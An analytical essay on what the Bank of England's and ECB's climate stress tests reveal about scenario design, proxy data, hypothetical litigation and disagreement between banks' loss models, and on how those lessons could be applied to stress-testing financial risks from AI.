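The CBES took about 11 months from its launch on 8 June 2021 to its results on 24 May 2022. Preparation took longer. The Bank of England had published a discussion paper in December 2019 and draft guidance in April 2021 to help firms prepare, according to *The 2021 biennial exploratory scenario on the financial risks from climate change*. When the results appeared, the balance sheets behind them were almost 17 months old.

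This delay did limited harm to the climate exercise. Carbon prices rose slightly more during the exercise than in the first year of the Early Action scenario, and fuel prices rose much more, but the expected climate of 2050 hardly changed.

AI is changing faster than the climate. In late 2026, the leading developers were releasing new models every few months, and sometimes only weeks apart. An exercise that took as long to run as the CBES would span several releases.

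A supervisor's assessment can need additions within months, as it did earlier in the year. In April 2026, the FPC judged that firms' use of AI did not yet threaten the financial system. Days later, the AI company Anthropic launched Mythos, a model with powerful coding abilities that could help attackers find and exploit software flaws. The Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, said that Anthropic may have "found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open", according to CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*. The April judgement concerned firms' own use of AI and could still be correct, but by July the Bank was reporting that recent advances in AI had increased the risks from cyberattacks and operational failures.

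Formal tests have followed more slowly. In October the Bank was still considering a stress test of turmoil caused by AI, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reported that the Bank confirmed in November that it would include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 operational resilience test. That test will therefore begin at least eight months after Mythos launched.

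Supervisors can't run a bottom-up exercise every time a developer releases a model, but they can write scenarios that stay relevant for longer. A scenario based on a particular model's capabilities may be obsolete before banks submit their results. A scenario in which payments stop for three days, or call-centre companies lose half their revenue, remains usable because a new model changes how likely the event is but not how much it would cost. In February 2022 the Bank launched a second round of the CBES, asking firms to reconsider their responses under different assumptions. A second round of an AI exercise could also update the scenario.

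### When front-loading becomes a forecast

Moving an event forward is reasonable when its date has little effect on the loss. A flood damages much the same houses in 2022 as in 2025, and in either year the lender recovers less if the owners default. The date also matters little for a cyberattack or an outage at an AI provider. Either could happen on any day, so a supervisor can set it on 1 January without predicting that date.

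Compressing a long horizon into a shorter one is harder to justify when people would have used the intervening years to adapt. Companies need time to replace furnaces and power stations, so a carbon price rise over three years does more harm than the same rise over 20. The ECB's short scenario usefully tests an abrupt policy change, but it does not measure the cost of the whole transition. The Bank's No Additional Action scenario has a similar problem, because by 2080 some towns would have built flood defences and some people would have moved away.

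Job losses from AI are like the carbon price in this respect. If the losses were spread over ten years, many of the affected workers would retire or find other work, but if they were compressed into two, far more would be unemployed at once, with mortgages to pay. A supervisor may well want to test the two-year case, but it should present the result as the cost of sudden displacement, which could be far higher than that of gradual displacement.

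Dates in AI scenarios are also harder to interpret, because there is no agreed timeline to compare them with. The Bank of England could state that 3.3°C of warming was likely only later in the century, so readers knew roughly how far it had brought the damage forward. If a central bank published a scenario in which AI took over most call-centre work in 2028, readers could not tell whether the bank had brought the event forward or expected it then. Saying that the scenario was not a forecast would help only a little, because investors might still treat 2028 as the official view.

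Supervisors could reduce this risk by leaving out calendar dates. An estimate the Bank published in July 2026 found that a hypothetical fall in AI share prices could reduce UK GDP by up to 2.2 percentage points, according to LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns* (2026). The Bank did not need to predict when the fall would happen. A longer scenario could number its years from a trigger, such as the first large wave of AI-related redundancies, and banks could run it at a slow and a fast pace. The difference between the results would show how much of the loss came from the speed of the change.

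## Working with missing data: proxies, questionnaires and hypothetical cases

In the climate exercises, banks had to apply the supervisor's scenario to particular companies and homes, but they often lacked the data. To work out what a $900 carbon price would cost a borrower, for example, a bank needs to know the borrower's emissions, and many companies did not publish theirs. Supervisors let banks fill many of the gaps with proxies, which are estimates used in place of missing measurements. For questions that no estimate could settle, the ECB scored banks on their capabilities, and the Bank of England asked insurers about hypothetical lawsuits.

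### What banks did not know

Carbon accounting divides a company's emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 is what the company emits itself, Scope 2 comes from the energy it buys, and Scope 3 covers the rest of its supply chain and the use of its products. For a carmaker, Scope 3 includes emissions from making the steel it buys and from the fuel its customers burn. Scope 3 is the hardest to measure, with 15 separate elements, and the ECB found that it was the main source of emissions in most of the 22 industries it examined.

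To assess physical risk, banks needed to know where companies' assets were, since a manufacturer's head office address doesn't show whether its factories could flood. Banks in the CBES often lacked these locations, and few looked at hazards other than inland floods and tropical cyclones. The Bank of England also found that banks had trouble assigning large customers to an industry, which weakened even their sector-level estimates.

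Mortgage lenders needed energy ratings, but much of the UK's housing had no up-to-date rating, and EU countries had no common rules for producing them.

Borrowers' transition plans were the hardest missing data to quantify. A steelmaker replacing its furnaces may be a much safer borrower than a competitor with the same emissions and no plan. The Bank of England told firms to count a large borrower's plans only if they were already under way and highly likely to be completed. This requirement kept vague promises out of the loss figures, though it probably made some borrowers with serious but early plans look riskier than they were. For smaller borrowers, firms inferred some adaptation from their sector's output path.

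### How proxies filled the gaps

The ECB asked each bank for the emissions and revenue of its 15 largest corporate borrowers in each of 22 industries. Large companies are more likely than small ones to publish these figures, but 70–80% of the emissions data was still based on proxies, according to Natixis' *ECB climate stress test unveils shortcomings in climate risk management*.

In *AFME overview of the key learnings by industry*, Usherwood and Liesegang (2022) surveyed 12 of the banks for the Association for Financial Markets in Europe, a trade body. All 12 had used proxies for both emissions and energy ratings. About half had assigned companies an industry average or a standard emissions figure for their industry. Some had also filled gaps by scaling emissions to revenue.

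An industry average can give a reasonable estimate of total emissions and still lead a bank to misjudge defaults. Suppose two cement makers each have revenue of €100 million and a profit of €12 million. One emits 60,000 tonnes a year and the other 140,000, but the bank assigns both the average of 100,000. If the carbon price rises by €100 per tonne and neither can raise its own prices, the bank expects each to pay €10 million and stay in profit. In fact, one pays €6 million, while the other pays €14 million and makes a loss.

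Scaling by revenue causes a different error. If the oil price doubles, an oil company's revenue may double while it pumps the same number of barrels, and its estimated emissions then double too.

Estimates of Scope 3 emissions varied most. The ECB found that banks reported widely different figures for the same company, partly because they used different methods and partly because they bought data from suppliers whose figures differed. The ECB's instructions for the exercise, *Climate risk stress test* (2021), had included examples of proxies for Scope 3 emissions, but banks still did not use a common method. Two lenders to the same company could therefore estimate different losses even if they used the same credit model.

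65% of banks used proxies to assign energy ratings to homes, often based on the year of construction, energy costs or both. Banks could not rate 13% of their property collateral at all, a larger share than they placed in either of the two best bands.

Small errors in these ratings could have large effects on individual borrowers in the CBES, because banks assumed that homes unable to reach band E would become impossible to sell. An estimate based on the age of a house could determine whether the bank valued it as a home or as a plot of land. In the Early Action scenario, banks expected to write off about 36% of their lending on homes that were rated F or G and could not be improved beyond those bands. Such homes made up less than 1% of mortgage lending, so errors would not have changed total losses much.

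Some banks in the CBES also approximated the losses on their largest corporate borrowers and then extended the results to thousands of smaller ones. Any error in the first estimates carried over into the second.

The Bank collected some evidence on the quality of the estimates. Life insurers had to report how many locations they had used to assess physical risk for each large company they invested in. A supervisor could then distinguish an estimate based on one office from one based on 40 factories, even if both produced the same loss.

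### Relying on outside models

Banks and insurers bought models as well as data. The Bank of England found that few banks had built their own climate models and that many relied on a small number of outside suppliers. Some banks understood what they had bought better than others.

General insurers had the most experience with such models because they already used them to estimate losses from storms and floods. But many could not set their models to match the rainfall, sea levels and other physical conditions in the Bank's scenarios. The Bank had anticipated this and asked firms to report where their figures for 13 physical variables differed from its own. The more capable insurers identified what a model left out, such as storm surges on the UK's west coast, and adjusted the model.

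The insurers that made these adjustments typically reported much higher losses. This may be because the insurers with the most to lose had invested the most in modelling. But the Bank's own analysis also suggested that the standard models understated the risk. Insurers projected that average annual losses in the UK would rise by about 50% by the end of the No Additional Action scenario. Bank staff used more conservative assumptions and found the increase could be up to four times higher.

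Agreement between firms is also harder to interpret when they depend on a few suppliers. If five banks use the same flood model and report similar losses, the supervisor has one estimate rather than five. The results would be more informative if each firm named its supplier and listed its adjustments.

### Scoring banks on their capabilities

As well as loss figures, the ECB relied on a questionnaire about how each bank governed, designed, checked and used its climate stress tests, and scored the answers from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). At the end of 2021, 61 of the 104 banks had no climate stress-testing framework.

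By asking banks about causes, the ECB learned that missing data was only part of the problem. Of the banks without a framework, 23% gave data as the main reason. More than 30% of all banks said that Covid had made the work less of a priority. KPMG's *2022 ECB climate risk stress test* reports that governance and risk appetite (who is responsible and how much risk the bank will accept) received the worst scores, with 74% of banks getting a 3 or 4.

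Follow-up questions also made it harder for banks to look better prepared than they were. Of the banks with a framework, 93% had a process for checking it. But in three-quarters of those banks, the business area that built the framework was also responsible for checking it. Only 19% of the banks with a framework used it when deciding whether to make a loan.

A supervisor can verify answers like these by asking for documents, which isn't possible for a loss projected for 2050. But the ECB graded banks relative to their peers, so a good score could mean only that a bank was ahead of a weak group. And a bank with excellent procedures could still have lent heavily to oil refineries.

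### Seven hypothetical lawsuits

Climate lawsuits were an even harder problem. Their number was growing, but insurers had too few rulings to estimate how often companies would lose or what the damages would be. The Bank of England therefore wrote seven hypothetical cases, told general insurers to assume that the claimants had won, and asked which of their policies would pay out.

In four of the cases, a company:

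- is liable for damage from extreme weather because of its own contribution to climate change;
- has to stop or sharply reduce carbon-intensive activities because they violate human rights;
- has misled customers or investors about its environmental record, known as greenwashing;
- has kept selling a product that it knew government climate policy would make redundant.

The other three concerned a utility that had prepared negligently for climate change, an asset manager whose directors had understated climate risks, and a lender that had financed heavy emitters.

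The greenwashing case shows how the exercise worked. A court has found that a manufacturer falsely labelled its products as environmentally friendly, and has ordered it to pay large sums to customers or investors. An insurer completing the exercise would go through the following steps:

1. **Select the policies.** From a UN list of industries exposed to the climate transition, the insurer takes the three that bring it the most premium. It groups policies with the same wording until it has covered at least half of the premium in each industry.
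2. **Decide whether they would pay.** It marks each group "likely" or "unlikely" to pay. General liability insurance mainly covers injury and property damage, so it might not respond. Directors' and officers' insurance covers claims against a company's managers, and might respond if investors said that those managers had misled them.
3. **Estimate the amounts.** It reports the most the policies could pay and its own estimate of the probable maximum loss, before and after reinsurance, which is the cover that insurers buy for themselves. It adds the cost of defending a claim.
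4. **Explain the answer.** It lists the exclusions and assumptions it relied on.

The Bank of England also told insurers not to dismiss a case by assuming that the manufacturer had committed a crime, which policies commonly exclude, or that its share price had not moved, so investors had lost nothing.

Insurers judged that directors' and officers' policies were the most likely to pay, particularly in the cases on greenwashing, asset managers' directors and lending to heavy emitters. A large global company typically has more than £100 million of this cover, with each insurer providing between £2 million and £7.5 million. The participating insurers had written around 8,500 such policies. Several said they often pay for a company's legal defence even if the company wins.

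The Bank of England also reported that several insurers in the exercise could not easily use their own records to find and add up policies by wording or industry. They would need to do this after a real ruling on any subject.

The Bank assumed each verdict so that it didn't have to predict what courts would do. The results therefore show who would bear a loss, but they can't be used to price the risk. The Bank also excluded policies from earlier years and told insurers to rely on what they had meant their wording to cover. Both choices made the work manageable, but they left out two sources of unexpected losses for liability insurers. Old policies may cover harm that comes to light much later, and a court may read the wording differently than the insurer intended.

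### Does running a test create data?

Supervisors hoped that requiring firms to take part would lead them to collect better data, and there is some evidence that it did. The Bank of England had asked firms to speak to their largest borrowers, and some firms sent these borrowers partly completed surveys about their climate risks and plans. The Bank concluded that the CBES had improved risk management and exposed gaps in data and models.

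The ECB's evidence is less clear. In a November 2021 report, it found that 13% of banks had started to build climate risk into their regular stress tests. In the 2022 exercise, 41% said they had a climate stress-testing framework. The ECB thought the exercise might have encouraged banks to develop these frameworks, but it had asked different questions each time.

Much of the new data consisted of purchased estimates rather than new measurements. In the survey by Usherwood and Liesegang, about a third of banks already had the data they needed, mainly because they had collected it from outside suppliers. The rest bought missing emissions figures and energy ratings. Only one bank said it had obtained energy ratings and property locations directly from clients.

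Proxies can also make a result look more exact than it is. The ECB reported that, at the median bank, the 22 high-emitting industries supplied 65.2% of the interest income from non-financial companies. This share can be calculated precisely, but it is a crude proxy for climate risk. Those industries make up about 54% of the EU economy and include construction, real estate and retail. The most emissions-intensive of them accounted for 21% of the income that banks reported. Usherwood and Liesegang, whose members had an interest in a lower number, rightly objected that the headline could mislead and that the electricity sector includes renewable energy companies as well as coal plants.

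Proxies were good enough to show which industries deserved attention, but they were a poor basis for setting the interest rate on one company's loan. Emissions differ so much between industries such as oil refining and retail that moderate errors rarely change the ranking. The ECB reduced this problem by publishing how much of the emissions data was estimated and by reporting unrated homes as a separate group. A supervisor could also recalculate each result with high and low values for the proxy.

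Supervisors also cannot use a stress test to make companies outside the financial system disclose data. The ECB expected EU disclosure rules, then under discussion, to replace many proxies with companies' own figures. In December 2025, EU lawmakers agreed to limit those rules to companies with more than 1,000 employees and turnover above €450 million. Banks will therefore still have to estimate emissions for many smaller borrowers.

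### The missing data on AI

A supervisor preparing an AI scenario would face similar gaps, although firms could fill some of them more easily.

| Climate gap | AI equivalent | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| **A company's own emissions** | Which AI model supports which decision | The bank, by keeping an inventory |
| **Supply-chain emissions** | Which AI developer and cloud company stand behind a software vendor | The vendor, if its contract requires this |
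| **Energy rating of a home** | How well a model performs the task the bank uses it for | The bank, by testing it |
| **Transition plan** | What the bank would use if the model stopped working | The bank, by trying the fallback |
| **Location of assets** | How much of a borrower's revenue comes from work AI could do | The borrower |

In the UK, the best evidence comes from surveys by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) set a baseline. *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, gives the survey's figures on suppliers. The regulators published the next survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), in October 2026. The 2026 figures below come from Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From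 The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Firms using AI** | 75% | 86% |
| **AI supplied by third parties** | A third of uses | 39% of systems |
| **Share of the three largest cloud providers** | 73% | 79% |
| **Share of the three largest model providers** | 44% | 54% |

Dependence on outside suppliers appears to be growing, but the change probably can't be measured as precisely as the table implies. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautioned that the regulators had changed both which firms they surveyed and what the questions covered. Only 105 of the 196 firms completed the full survey in 2026.

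Third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms considered highly material. Lewis Silkin reported that firms described many of their cloud suppliers as both critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving them.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, looked at the same problem across countries in its October 2025 report, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*. The Bank of England contributed to the report, and Breeden cited it. The board said that authorities' monitoring was still at an early stage and was hindered by data gaps and a lack of common definitions.

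Industry averages would be even less useful for AI dependence than they were for emissions. When a bank adds up its borrowers' emissions, errors in the averages may partly cancel out. The risk from AI providers, however, depends on which firms share one. Suppose ten banks each rely on a single model. One model's failure would stop all ten banks if they share it, but only one bank if each uses a different model. The average bank depends on one model in both cases, so supervisors need the names of the providers.

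A bank does not always know which companies supply its AI. It may buy fraud-detection software from one company, which uses a model from a second, which runs in the data centres of a third. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February, members of an industry group reported that they had limited knowledge of how suppliers designed and updated their models, and that suppliers sometimes made changes at short notice. The group was working on ways to make these supply chains more transparent.

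Unlike Scope 3 emissions data, the missing facts about suppliers' AI models already exist in somebody's records, and a contract could oblige a supplier to disclose them. But they go out of date faster than a factory's location, because a software vendor can change the model behind its product overnight. A bank would therefore need notice of changes as well as an annual list. Firms would also have to count AI use cases in the same way. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a consortium member's warning in June that firms did not define a use case consistently.

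Banks also find it difficult to check the models they buy. In the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), several participants said that the usual approach, which relies on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs, would not work for increasingly complex AI. They favoured testing and monitoring the results instead. The CBES offers some support for this view, since the insurers that tested their outside models against the scenario were the ones that found what was missing.

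It is also difficult to estimate which borrowers AI might displace. AI can help one company and ruin its competitor, so an industry average could show almost no effect. A bank would learn more by asking its largest borrowers what they sell, who buys it and whether those customers have begun to use AI for the same work.

The ECB's questionnaire would transfer well to AI risk if supervisors asked for evidence. Nearly every bank could say that it had a fallback for its main AI provider, so it would be better to ask when the bank last switched to the fallback and how long that took. The FCA already expects firms to maintain such options and to understand their reliance on any single model, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). Scoring each bank against a fixed standard would also be better than scoring it against its peers, because most banks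 may be equally unprepared.

Regulators are also starting to build a loss history. According to Legal 500, the FCA has confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. If firms report consistently, future scenarios could draw on these real cases.

### Hypothetical cases for AI disputes

The litigation exercise may be the easiest part of the CBES to adapt to AI. Courts have settled few disputes over losses caused by AI, so a supervisor can't estimate how they will rule, but it can assume a ruling and ask who would pay.

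| Hypothetical ruling | Who might bear the loss |
|---|---|
| A lender's AI model unlawfully rejected loan applicants | The lender, the model's supplier or their insurers |
| A company misled investors about what its AI could do | The company, its directors or their insurers |
| An AI agent made payments that the customer had not authorised | The customer, the bank or the agent's developer |
| An AI provider changed its model without warning, and a bank's customers lost money | The bank, the provider or their insurers |

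In the last case, a bank uses an outside model to answer customers' questions about their mortgages. The provider updates the model, which then gives thousands of customers the wrong deadline for renewing a fixed rate. A court orders the bank to compensate them. The bank would identify every contract covering that model and mark whether it could "likely" recover the money from the provider. It would also report any cap on the provider's liability, how much notice the provider had to give of changes, and how many customers could have received wrong answers before staff noticed. Firms are already negotiating terms on liability and notice of model updates with AI suppliers, according to Lewis Silkin.

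The supervisor should put the same case to the insurers of both companies. In the CBES, only insurers answered the litigation questions. A bank might expect to recover £50 million from a provider whose contract caps its liability at £1 million. If the bank's insurer also excludes the claim, the bank will have to absorb most of the loss. None of the three would discover this by examining only its own position.

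The Bank of England's instruction to rely on the insurer's intended meaning would also need to change. The meaning of a policy that does not mention AI is easier to dispute, so insurers should report one figure based on their own reading and another based on the least favourable reading a court might adopt.

Insurers would also need to group and add up their policies by the AI model their customers use. The Bank had them sort policies by industry, which made sense when the risk of a lawsuit depended on what a company produced. But an AI provider may serve hospitals, retailers and banks, and a single faulty update could lead to claims from all of them. Few customers may be able to tell their insurer which model they use.

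## How firms turned scenarios into losses, and how far they disagreed

Once a bank had a scenario and some data on a borrower, it had to estimate how much of its loan it would lose. The Bank of England and the ECB left much of this calculation to the banks, so the headline losses reflect the banks' modelling choices as well as the scenarios. Banks that lent to the same company often reached very different estimates.

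### From a carbon price to a loss on one loan

Banks estimate the loss on a loan by multiplying three numbers:

**expected credit loss = exposure × PD × LGD**

The exposure is the amount the borrower owes. The probability of default (PD) is the chance that the borrower fails to repay, and loss given default (LGD) is the share of the loan the lender loses if that happens. If a bank lends €50 million to a company with a PD of 1% over the next year and an LGD of 40%, its expected loss is €200,000. The actual loss will be either nothing or about €20 million, so the figure is useful mainly as an average over many loans.

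Under a fixed balance sheet, the exposure stays the same, and the bank has to estimate a new probability of default (PD) and loss given default (LGD). The ECB's instructions for its three-year scenario described two ways a higher carbon price hurts a borrower. The higher price raises the borrower's costs, and it weakens the wider economy, which reduces demand for the borrower's products. Banks could use their own models for both effects.

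Suppose the borrower is a glassmaker that earns €25 million a year before paying €8 million in interest. A bank might reason as follows:

1. **Costs.** The glassmaker emits 200,000 tonnes a year. If the carbon price rises by €100 a tonne, close to the rise of about $100 in the ECB's scenario, its costs go up by €20 million.
2. **Pass-through.** It raises its own prices and recovers 60% of the extra cost from customers. The remaining €8 million comes out of its profit.
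3. **Profit.** Profit before interest falls to €17 million, which covers the interest bill about twice instead of three times.
4. **PD.** In the bank's records, about 4% of companies with this level of interest cover default within a year, compared with 1% of companies as profitable as the glassmaker used to be.
5. **LGD.** Gas-fired furnaces are worth less to a buyer when carbon is expensive, so the bank raises its LGD from 40% to 50%.

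The expected loss is now €50 million × 4% × 50%, or €1 million, five times the original figure. The bank would then add the effect of a weaker economy.

Pass-through is one of the hardest of these steps to estimate because it depends on how customers and competitors react. Changing the pass-through assumption alone can greatly change the result.

| Share of extra cost passed on | Profit before interest | PD | Expected loss |
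|---|---|---|---|
| **90%** | €23 million | 1.2% | €0.3 million |
| **60%** | €17 million | 4% | €1 million |
| **20%** | €9 million | 12% | €3 million |

Two banks could assume the same carbon price and the same emissions for a company and still report losses that differ by a factor of ten. The Bank of England found that the better banks in the CBES estimated how demand would respond to higher prices, and therefore how much of the carbon cost companies could recover.

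Small differences also build up over time. A 4% annual probability of default becomes about 18% over five years. Over 30 years, the bank also has to guess when the glassmaker will replace its furnaces.

Banks could not analyse every borrower individually, so the Bank of England asked them to do this for at least their 100 largest corporate borrowers, where the exposure was above £10 million, and let them use sector output paths for the rest. It warned that a sector path could be a poor guide to one company. The path for electricity supply, for example, included more and more renewable power, so a bank that applied it to a gas-fired power station would probably underestimate the loss.

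### What UK banks and insurers reported

The Bank of England said the losses projected in the CBES were equivalent to reducing annual profits by around 10–15% on average. It judged that firms could bear the cost of a transition without a substantial effect on their capital, partly out of earnings and partly by charging riskier sectors more for loans, but warned that lower profits would make firms more vulnerable to other shocks.

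Banks projected climate-related credit losses of about £110 billion with late action. This was 30% more than with early action, which implies early-action losses of roughly £85 billion. With no additional action, they projected total loan losses just over 50% above normal, a smaller increase than with late action.

Industries vulnerable to the transition made up about 14% of banks' corporate lending but accounted for around a third of provisions, the money banks set aside for bad loans. In mining, manufacturing, transport, and wholesale and retail trade, the Bank of England reported average losses of 35% of lending over the 30 years, more than twice the rate for corporate lending as a whole. If banks lost half of what defaulting borrowers owed, borrowers owing 70% of the money would have to default to produce that loss. Banks could therefore absorb the total losses even while projecting widespread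 defaults in some industries.

Insurers' invested assets lost 8% of their value with early action, 11% with late action and 15% with no additional action. No additional action was therefore the worst scenario for insurers, but not for banks. This was partly because banks counted loans that went bad before 2050, while insurers revalued shares and bonds whose prices already reflected the damage expected after 2050. Banks might also have reported larger losses with no additional action if they had revalued their loans in the same way.

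Life insurers held most of these assets, and their losses in the worst scenario were about £200 billion. The Bank of England estimated that insurers' shareholders would bear only about a tenth of this. Policyholders would bear much of the rest, because customers take the investment risk in many pension and savings products. The results were reassuring about insurers' solvency, but much less so about retirement savings.

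### How Bank staff corrected the figures

Bank staff tested some of the submissions, and each of the three main tests pointed to higher losses.

| Projection | What firms submitted | What staff found |
|---|---|---|
| **Banks' losses on corporate loans, no additional action** | Much lower than in the two transition scenarios | Could be 40% higher |
| **Life insurers' investment losses, late action and no additional action** | Widely different from firm to firm | Could be around 50% higher |
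| **Annual UK insurance losses, no additional action** | Up by about 50% | The increase could be up to four times higher |

The correction for corporate loans is firmer than the one for UK insurance, because staff were filling gaps in the modelling that the banks had acknowledged. For insurance, staff chose more conservative assumptions, so the figure there is closer to an upper estimate than a best guess. Under those assumptions, the premiums needed to cover the risk would rise by about a third on average and almost fourfold in the worst-hit postcodes.

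Low loss estimates among life insurers may have come partly from how they modelled share prices. The Bank of England found that many assumed a company's share price would move in line with its income, without allowing for its debts. Suppose a company's business is worth £100 million and it owes £60 million, so its shares are worth £40 million. If the business loses 10% of its value, the lenders are still owed £60 million and the shares fall to £30 million, a drop of 25%. A model that ignores the debt would show a drop of only 10%.

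The correction to corporate loans also weakened one of the exercise's main findings, that late action would cause banks the largest losses. It would raise banks' total losses with no additional action to about the same level as with late action, so the finding depended on models that the banks knew to be incomplete. The finding that banks lose less with early action than with late action is more reliable, because mortgage losses were much lower without a sharp recession.

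### The ECB's €70 billion

Losses in the ECB's three short climate scenarios totalled around €70 billion across the 41 banks that supplied projections. The ordinary stress test of 2021 produced credit and market losses of almost €400 billion across 50 banks, according to Sustainable Investor's *ECB climate stress tests find bank practices lacking*.

The ECB said that its figure "significantly understates the actual risk", for four reasons:

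- **Mild scenarios.** The economy kept growing, whereas an ordinary stress test includes a severe downturn.
- **Weak data and models.** Banks captured climate factors only in a rudimentary way.
- **No supervisory corrections.** The ECB did not add its own adjustments to the banks' projections.
- **Limited coverage.** The exercise covered only about a third of the 41 banks' exposures.

Multiplying €70 billion by three to correct for the limited coverage would assume that the exposures left out were just as vulnerable as the company loans and mortgages included. The ECB's reasons also all imply that the figure is too low, while some of the banks' choices pushed losses up. Most banks left insurance and public disaster relief out of the drought scenario, which the ECB thought probably exaggerated their losses. In the flood scenario, fewer than a quarter of banks allowed for private insurance.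 The true figure could well be higher than €70 billion, but the exercise gives little idea of how much higher.

Losses in the banks' trading books were very small. Banks reported that their hedges, which are positions meant to gain value when others lose it, more than offset their losses on shares. Their results were no worse overall in heavily polluting industries than in cleaner ones, even though the scenario hit the polluters hardest. The ECB concluded that banks had not yet properly built climate risk into their market risk models.

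### Models that barely responded

The ECB found a similar problem in banks' loan models. It compared how much worse each industry's output was in the disorderly scenario than in the orderly one with how far banks had raised that industry's probability of default (PD). Except in mining, large differences in output did not lead to major differences in PD. The hot house world scenario reduced output in every industry the ECB plotted, but banks did not adjust their estimates of loss given default (LGD) to match.

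Total projected losses also varied little across the three 30-year scenarios, staying between roughly 0.15% and 0.2% of performing loans (those that borrowers are still repaying) in each decade. The ECB still found that losses were lowest in an orderly transition. This agrees with its other research, but the gaps between scenarios are small compared with the faults in the models.

Most banks had adapted their existing credit models, often adding the carbon price as the only climate variable. About 10% of the banks that supplied projections, or roughly four banks, ignored climate factors and used ordinary economic variables. Another 10% or so took a more advanced approach, analysing large borrowers individually with actual data and allowing for both the direct cost of carbon and its indirect effects.

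A low loss can therefore mean either that the borrower is safe or that the model does not respond to the scenario. A supervisor could tell which by asking the bank to rerun the loan with the carbon price doubled. If an oil refinery's probability of default hardly changes, the problem is probably in the model.

### The same borrower, a tenfold difference

The clearest evidence of disagreement came from companies that had borrowed from more than one bank in the CBES. These companies made up about a fifth of the banks' most significant corporate exposures. The Bank of England found that, on average, the highest estimated loss rate for a shared borrower was around ten times the lowest.

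Bank of England staff then tested how much this mattered for total losses, using a method described in *Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario (CBES)*, a set of slides on the results by Adeleye, Claus and Monclin-Evans. For each shared borrower, staff took the lowest loss rate that any bank had submitted and applied it to every bank's loans to that borrower. They then repeated the calculation with the highest rate.

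The table shows how this works for two invented banks that have each lent £100 million to each of two companies.

| | Bank A's estimate | Bank B's estimate | Both use the lowest rate | Both use the highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Loss on company X** | £2 million | £18 million | £4 million | £36 million |
| **Loss on company Y** | £16 million | £4 million | £8 million | £32 million |
| **Total** | £18 million | £22 million | £12 million | £68 million |

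The two banks submitted combined losses of £40 million. The total would be £12 million with the lowest rates (0.3 times what they submitted) and £68 million with the highest (1.7 times). In the CBES, the range for shared borrowers was 0.21 to 2.31 times the submitted losses with early action and 0.22 to 2.27 times with late action. With early action, submitted losses of £1 billion could therefore have been anywhere from £210 million to £2.31 billion, depending on which banks' rates were used.

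In the example, the banks disagree completely about which company is in trouble, yet their totals are close. Similarly, in the CBES, estimates for a single borrower differed about tenfold, but the highest total corporate loss rate submitted by any bank was only about twice the lowest. When a bank adds up hundreds of loans, some of its high and low estimates cancel out. A supervisor who saw only the totals would have thought the banks agreed far more than they did.

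The staff test's range is wider than the range of the banks' actual totals, because it combines the most optimistic view of every borrower, and no bank was necessarily the most optimistic about all of them. Some of the differences were also legitimate. The Bank of England attributed the disagreement partly to banks' different views of whether borrowers would carry out their transition plans, and partly to differences in the loans themselves. A bank whose loan is secured on a factory should expect to lose less than one with no security, even if both think the company equally likely to fail. Comparing probabilities of default instead of loss rates would remove much of the effect of differences in the loans.

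### Free or prescribed methods

The Bank of England could have avoided much of this disagreement by telling firms exactly how to calculate their losses, but it wanted them to develop their own methods. This helped reveal weaknesses. If every bank had used the same formula, nobody would have discovered that banks differed tenfold on the same company, and fewer banks would have had to think about pass-through or transition plans. Letting firms choose their methods also made their results hard to compare, because a high loss could come from a risky loan book or a cautious model.

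A prescribed method makes it easier to tell whether firms' losses differ because of what they own or how they model it. When Bank staff recalculated life insurers' losses by a common method, the range between firms narrowed. Differences in what the insurers owned explained only part of the original range, so the rest came from how they had modelled the losses.

But when firms share a method, they can all make the same error. Suppose a supervisor had told all banks to assume that the glassmaker would pass on 60% of its extra costs. Banks with identical loans would all have reported an expected loss of €1 million. If the true share was 20%, every figure would have been too low by two-thirds, yet the figures would have looked reliable because the banks agreed.

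The ECB's approach fell between these two. It prescribed the scenarios, the industry categories and many accounting rules, including an assumption that loans in default never recover. It left banks to decide how a carbon price would affect a borrower's probability of default, the step on which they had the least experience. Parisi explained that the ECB then challenged banks' estimates using its own top-down models. The prescribed parts made the submissions similar in form but not necessarily comparable, because a bank that ignored climate factors could still fill in the same template as one that had studied each large borrower.

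For a new risk, the best approach is probably to use both methods on the same loans. Firms would first submit their own estimates, then recalculate only a sample with a standard formula to keep the extra work manageable. Their own estimates would show how they think about the risk, while the standard formula would make it possible to compare whose loans are riskier.

### Giving every bank the same AI case

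Comparing banks' estimates would be especially useful for AI because it does not require knowing the true loss. Banks hold different loans, but a supervisor could invent borrowers, give every bank the same borrower accounts, loan terms and scenario, and ask each for a PD and an LGD. The seven hypothetical lawsuits in the CBES were a partial precedent, but insurers applied them to their own policies, so their answers reflected differences in those policies as well as in judgement.

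A hypothetical call-centre company has revenue of £80 million, a wage bill of £60 million and other costs of £12 million, so its profit is £8 million. It uses AI to halve its wage bill, and pays the AI provider £6 million a year. If its clients keep paying the same prices, its profit rises to £32 million. If competition forces it to cut prices by 40%, its profit falls to zero. If its clients use AI themselves instead, it may lose all its business.

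Banks had to estimate how much of a cost the glassmaker could pass on to customers, whereas here they have to estimate how much of a saving the company could keep. Their estimates could vary even more than in the CBES, because AI might make the company either safer or insolvent. The supervisor should therefore publish the full set of default probabilities, since the ratio of the highest to the lowest would mean little if one bank expected almost no chance of default.

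Banks should also state the assumptions behind their answers, such as how far and how fast prices would fall. The supervisor could then change one assumption at a time. If two banks' PDs converge once both assume a 40% price cut, the banks had disagreed about competition; otherwise, the difference is in their credit models. A bank whose PD stays the same however far prices fall has the problem the ECB found in the climate exercise.

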